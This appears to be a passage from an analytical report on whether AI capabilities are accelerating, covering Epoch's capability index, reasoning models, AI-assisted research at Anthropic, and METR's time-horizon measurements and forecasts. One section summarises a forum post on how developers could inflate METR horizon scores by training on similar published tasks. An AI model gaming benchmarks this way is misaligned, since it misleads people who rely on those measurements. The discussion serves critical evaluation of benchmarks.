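The top score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, which makes the earlier trend look slower and the later one faster. Part of the acceleration may therefore be the end of an unusually slow year. How slow that year was is also unclear, because the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score is 115 to 133. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, GPT-4's lead over earlier models was much smaller and the following year's progress much larger.

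Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including exponential curves and curves that rise to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. It did this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, and the time horizon. The research organisation METR defines the time horizon as the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

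Three of the four measures showed acceleration, but on the fourth, WeirdML, a straight line predicted best. On the other three, several curves predicted almost equally well, so as of April 2026 the data did not show whether progress sped up once or keeps getting faster.

Newer scores add a little evidence. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026, the top score rose by 16 points, or about 15 points a year. This is consistent with a single change of pace in 2024 and doesn't suggest that the pace has kept rising for released models. But the two scores come from different editions of the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more benchmarks for the index in July 2026, and scores can shift slightly each time it is refitted.

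### More compute as a cause

Training compute has grown steadily since 2020, by about fivefold a year. In the formula Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Steady exponential growth in compute therefore adds the same number of points to the index every year and can't make it rise faster.

By a rough estimate from their figures, training compute would have had to grow about 30-fold a year, instead of fivefold, to raise the pace from 8.3 to 15.5 points on its own. A fivefold increase in compute adds 0.27 units of capability, or about 6 points, and better training methods and data add about 7 more each year. The effect of compute on capability is uncertain by a factor of two, but even on the most favourable estimate, compute would have had to grow 20-fold a year, which did not happen.

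GPT-5 is a clear example of progress that did not come from more training compute. It scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.5, which was released just over five months earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

### Training models to reason

Those later stages are the most likely cause of the 2024 change. Developers began using reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari agents, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. Models trained this way, known as reasoning models, learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

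Of the curves Epoch AI compared, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI warns that developers made several related changes within a few months, so the data can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer answers.

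The timing is an imperfect fit, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and just after the end of the estimate's confidence interval. Epoch AI's method may explain part of the mismatch. It required the two lines to meet, and a sudden jump in September can pull the meeting point earlier. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had already raised the record by four points in May, so reasoning was probably not the only cause.

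Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, which increased total training compute by only about 18%. By the formula above, that increase should add less than one point. R1 scored 139.3, while an updated V3 released two months after R1 scored 136.5. The difference is in the expected direction, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

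If reinforcement learning caused the change, part of the faster pace may be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A slide xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 implied 100% for that model. Going from 10% to 100% is a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but it raises total training compute only 1.8-fold. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute, unless developers shrink pre-training.

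The faster pace may also apply to only some kinds of work. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. WeirdML also tests programming, but it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Its results cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration might not show up in them.

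### How much AI research is done by AI

AI could also speed up its own development. If AI systems make researchers more productive, the researchers build better systems sooner, and those systems help even more. Developers have published striking figures about this, but most of these figures measure activity inside a company rather than the pace of progress.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a rating Anthropic made using its own models. Outsiders have measured much less. According to Epoch AI, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code representing a very high amount of effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2% a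 year earlier.

| Measure | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Code merged per day at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
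| Productivity with Anthropic's newest internal model | About 12 times as high as without AI | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Days with very-high-effort code in Codex | 2% in spring 2025; 8% in spring 2026 | Epoch AI |

The first four rows are self-reported, and none directly measures how much faster research advances. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a tool that does all of it instantly can at most double the number of projects the researcher finishes, unless the researcher switches to projects that need more code.

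Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise in merged code implies. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which is a large assumption because AI models can easily produce long-winded code. Under that assumption, all the economic models he tried implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

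Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Experiments have problems too. METR (2026) ran a second study of AI's effect on programmers, with 57 participants, but some developers and tasks dropped out in a way that could hide a much larger speedup, so METR decided to redesign the study.

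The writer Ramez Naam was sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would be surprising if AI were already transforming research at the company.

### The outside assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

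The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

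Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) puts the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and at 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the comparison would exaggerate the change if progress was unusually slow in the earlier period. METR gave very little weight to the staff polls.

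Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

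Epoch AI's scores for released models allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.6 in February 2024 to 146.4 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. By September 2026 it had reached 164, a rise of about 19 points a year, 1.5 times the earlier pace. The best score from any company rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and 17 in the second. A difference that small could easily be noise. Anthropic's larger gain partly reflects catching up, since it had fallen almost four points behind OpenAI by September 2025 and was two points behind a year later.

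Released models may show the change late. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public scores alone could still reflect one jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) However, adding those models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a few models from one company are limited evidence of a new trend. If the acceleration in unreleased models is real and lasting, the public index should rise noticeably faster than 15 points a year in 2027.

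### Progress compared with inputs

The index has also risen faster relative to training compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, the pace of 8.3 points a year before the break works out to about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the later pace of 15.5 points a year works out to about 22.

That calculation leaves out other inputs that have grown quickly, such as experiments, the computation models use when they answer, and practice problems for reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a total that includes all of them. Even after the break, each point takes more compute than the last, so absolute progress per FLOP has kept falling.

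The comparison looks much less favourable if AI assistance counts as an input. At Anthropic, merged code rose eightfold and staff reported a twelvefold rise in productivity, but the pace of progress roughly doubled. If merged code accurately measured research effort, each unit of effort would produce about a quarter as much progress as before, and each doubling of effort would raise the pace by only about 26%. More likely, the code count and the staff polls greatly exaggerate the increase in effort. These figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, or whether both are.

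Whether AI progress has accelerated matters for predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. For this feedback to continue, AI's contribution to research has to grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further improvements. A single doubling of the pace does not show that this is happening, since the next improvement in AI might add less than the last. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

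METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. There were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part, but people were still running the research during the doubling that METR measured.

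## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

In March 2023 the best AI system had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours. METR calls this task length the time horizon, and people now often compare its growth to Moore's law. If growth continues at the rates METR has fitted, the time horizon would reach a month of human work between early 2027 and early 2028. The trend has held up well when other researchers have reanalysed the data. But METR's published test suite can no longer measure the best models reliably, and its tasks are tidier than most real work.

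### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR estimates a model's time horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, try each task while METR times them. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours count as two hours.
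2. The model tries each task six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's results, ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t, where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are constants for that model. Each doubling of the human time lowers the logarithm of the odds by b.
4. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. At that point the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so t = 2^(a/b).

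tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives two points on the curve for OpenAI's GPT-5, measured on an earlier version of the suite. Its chance of success was 50% on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. Those points imply a b of about 0.56. The same curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance on a ten-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

A model that succeeds on half the tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When a model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. Solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't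 count as completing a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could have divided that work among themselves.

METR times people who have never seen the project before, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who knew the code well would probably finish sooner.

### The record since GPT-4

The next table shows some of METR's estimates. Those up to November 2025 come from METR (2026), the January announcement of the current suite.

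| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
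| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat too high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which moves a forecast by one or two months.

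The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks. METR calculated it for its original suite of 170 tasks and again for the current one:

| Models included | Original suite | Current suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% on the new suite and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and are better overall.

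Extrapolations from short periods are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might complete eight-hour tasks by then, but GPT-5 had reached only about two hours. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 easily passed eight hours.

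### From 12 hours to a working month

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so going from 12 hours to a month of work takes 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)). The dates below start from February 2026. The last column assumes that a model's 80% horizon stays 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. This gap adds about 2.5 doublings.

| Doubling time | 50% chance on a one-month task | 80% chance on a one-month task |
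|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 (11 months) | August 2027 (18 months) |
| 131 days | June 2027 (16 months) | May 2028 (27 months) |
| 196 days | February 2028 (25 months) | June 2029 (40 months) |

An employer would probably want more than 80% reliability. On GPT-5's curve, the chance of success reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. That figure is very uncertain because it depends on the curve's shape far from most of the data. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

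METR's early extrapolation was much too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and used a doubling time of 218 days. This put a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. The same calculation gives about 2.5 hours for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Some of the difference comes from the change of task suite, but most comes from faster growth. The team had warned that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point.

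### Too few long tasks

Estimating the length of tasks a model can complete requires both tasks it completes and tasks it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence about its upper limit. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

The current suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026 METR has warned that the suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days, in early November 2026 it would have passed 100 hours, about six times the longest horizon the suite can reliably measure.

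Having few tasks also makes the results easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post by the user shash42, points out that about 14 tasks covered the range from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in the original suite. METR had published descriptions of them, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could therefore train a model on similar problems and lengthen its horizon without improving it much at anything else. Developers could do this without intending to game the results, since they have commercial reasons to train models on such work anyway.

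The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in these estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

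A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the projected date for one-month tasks by three and a half to eight months. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. The times recorded for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this and asked METR for it.

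### What a tenfold increase means

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's data for 26 models. It used item-response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures. It let difficulty rise with human time along any curve.

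One analysis found that difficulty hardly increases as tasks go from 2 to 30 minutes long. A model that can handle the two-minute tasks can handle many of the half-hour ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Below 2 minutes and above 30, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes.

To check that the new curve was not just fitting noise more closely, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to four-fifths of the task families (groups of related tasks) and predicted the results on the rest. The new curve predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

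METR's figures suggest that the fast growth since 2024 mostly did not come from crossing the easy range. The horizon went from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in nine months, doubling about every 80 days. It then doubled about every 95 days up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that growth was all above the easy range.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They measured each model's ability directly, without converting difficulty into minutes, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published trend almost exactly. The chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of time. Their main concern for forecasts is that nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond the 30 hours the tasks cover. The horizon could jump quickly from two days to a month if month-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than two-day tasks, or stay at a few days for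 a long time if they are much harder. The extrapolation to 167 hours lies almost entirely in this unmeasured range.

### Three times longer and "three times more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) treat the trend as a measure of general capability. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year, and they write that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". They project systems more than 1,000 times as capable within six years.

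The arithmetic is right, since six years contain 10.3 doublings, but it applies only to the length of tasks. Suppose a model has GPT-5's curve and its horizon grows by a factor of 3.3. Its chance of completing a task of 2 hours 17 minutes rises from 50% to about 72%, which multiplies the chance by 1.45 and the odds by 2.6. On a ten-minute task, its chance rises only from 89% to 96%. These figures all describe the same improvement, and none is a better measure of the increase in capability than the others.

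Lewis (2026) compares capability to temperature in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. A day at 2°C is not twice as hot as one at 1°C, because 0°C isn't the absence of heat. Calling one system "ten times more capable" than another also requires a true zero, and nobody has one for capability. Moore's law doesn't have this problem because it counts the components on a chip, and a count has a true zero.

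O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. They project that AI will be 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, but this has no clear meaning beyond a forecast about task length. Their broader argument, that people underestimate exponential change, doesn't depend on the phrase "times more capable".

### Whether growth was already slowing

Growth that looks exponential can turn out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which accelerates until an inflection point and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow.

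Ge and colleagues' fit depends on how they measured error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives almost no weight to early models, since mistaking a 4-minute horizon for 8 minutes adds very little to the total. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon instead, so an error of a factor of two counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods make the comparison unfair, and say they want to show that a plateau is plausible, without offering their own forecast.

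Later models are fairly clear evidence against this curve. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on the original suite, so a curve with its inflection point then should level off a little above three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, which is more than twice that ceiling even after a generous reduction for the change of suite.

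Ge and colleagues prefer a more complex model in which a system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They found that the first sigmoid passed its inflection point in November 2024 and predicted that the second would do so on 6 June 2026. They reason that each technology improves quickly when it is new and then levels off. A series of such technologies can look like a smooth exponential, but only while new ones keep arriving. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids levels off once the last one has passed its inflection point.

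This version predicts nearly the same horizons as METR's original trend until July 2026 and a plateau after that. By February, both predictions were too low. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes gives less than four hours for that month. METR's published suite can't measure horizons after July, but the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its recent pace through September. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. That is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, although it covers only a few months.

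METR argues against fitting a sigmoid because, before growth slows, a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason to doubt any particular predicted ceiling, but Ge and colleagues are right that the data alone can't rule out a future plateau.

### If growth in compute slows

Task horizons and training compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that one depends on the other. In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and better algorithms come from investment in compute for research. Write g for growth rates, with H for the horizon, C for compute and A for algorithms:

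g_H = αg_C + βg_A

If algorithms improve in proportion to growth in compute, so that g_A = γg_C, then g_H = (α + βγ)g_C. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore double the horizon's doubling time.

The next table applies this rule to the one-month forecast. The first row uses the recent fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The middle row uses the 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity across the industry, and the last row uses the 1.5-fold growth that cheaper chips would provide if budgets stayed flat.

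| Yearly growth in compute | From an 89-day doubling time | From 131 days | From 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 11 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 2.5× | 19 months | 29 months | 43 months |
| 1.5× | 44 months | 65 months | 97 months |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its future compute and found that AI would reach an 80% success rate on one-month tasks seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

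The weak point in their argument is the assumption that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates. Training compute has kept growing at about the same rate, but METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half that for the whole period. If that acceleration is real, something besides training compute caused it. Other inputs, such as compute for experiments, may have grown faster, and if so, slower growth in those would matter too.

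AI could also take over more of the research. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a case in which better software alone makes progress faster and faster. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time until they reach one month. METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence for this, though its range for the increase in pace, as reported in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is a wide 1.3 to 3 times.

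The trend might also steepen for a mathematical reason. An AI system that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such a system is eventually built, growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. This argument gives little indication of when, and Kwa and colleagues add that an infinite horizon would not make a system arbitrarily capable.

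### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. METR's original study also ranked tasks by "messiness", a set of features that make them more like real work, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the main result. It shows that success on tidy tasks overstated how useful those models were, but they date from early 2025 or before, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do.

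METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than paid work. It also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Derek Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other fields, using existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons grew roughly exponentially in these fields too, but their lengths were very different, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all useful work. The measure hardly works in some fields, such as answering questions about videos, where METR found that how long a task takes a human was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed.

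Reports from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and ordinary work is large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Naam finds that models complete much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts predicted, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026. METR had no reliable measurements for the newest models, so he used extrapolated horizons, which may account for some of the gap. Staff may also describe tasks badly or give up early, making models look weaker than they are. Even so, companies that want to know what AI will do for them should give more weight to data on staff use than to a benchmark.

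In November 2026, METR tried to measure some of the missing abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents results on tasks related to AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that had more open-ended goals and were estimated to take people much longer. In one, models had to design a new test of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kinds of task and said the results did not surprise him.

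Deciding what to test is part of a researcher's job, and AI may not improve at it as quickly as it improves at programming. A model could reach a one-month horizon on well-specified software tasks and still need a person to choose them.

### Errors that recur from the hardware forecasts

Like Moravec, forecasters who extend METR's trend have to choose a doubling time, and they can find support for several. The choice matters less for them because they are extrapolating over far fewer doublings. Moravec's forecast spanned 20 doublings, so choosing 24 months instead of 12 moved the date back by 20 years. Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires only 3.8 doublings, and the fastest and slowest of METR's rates give dates 13 months apart.

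The threshold of a month of work is as open to question as the brain's computing power was. It is easier to understand, but it is a convenient round figure, and nobody has shown that important changes happen when AI reaches it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that some people cite METR's chart as proof that human-level AI is near and others as a sign of approaching catastrophe, although the chart measures neither.

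The trend in horizons by release date also includes the effects of rapidly growing budgets. Extending it assumes that whatever replaces that growth will be equally effective.

The largest gap in the hardware argument is its assumption that someone will write the right program. METR's trend doesn't need that assumption, at least for tasks like those in the suite, because it tracks what AI systems have done instead of the computing power available to them. Forecasters can also check its predictions soon enough to correct them. They will know by early 2027 whether the 89-day doubling time was right, provided METR has enough month-long tasks to test it.
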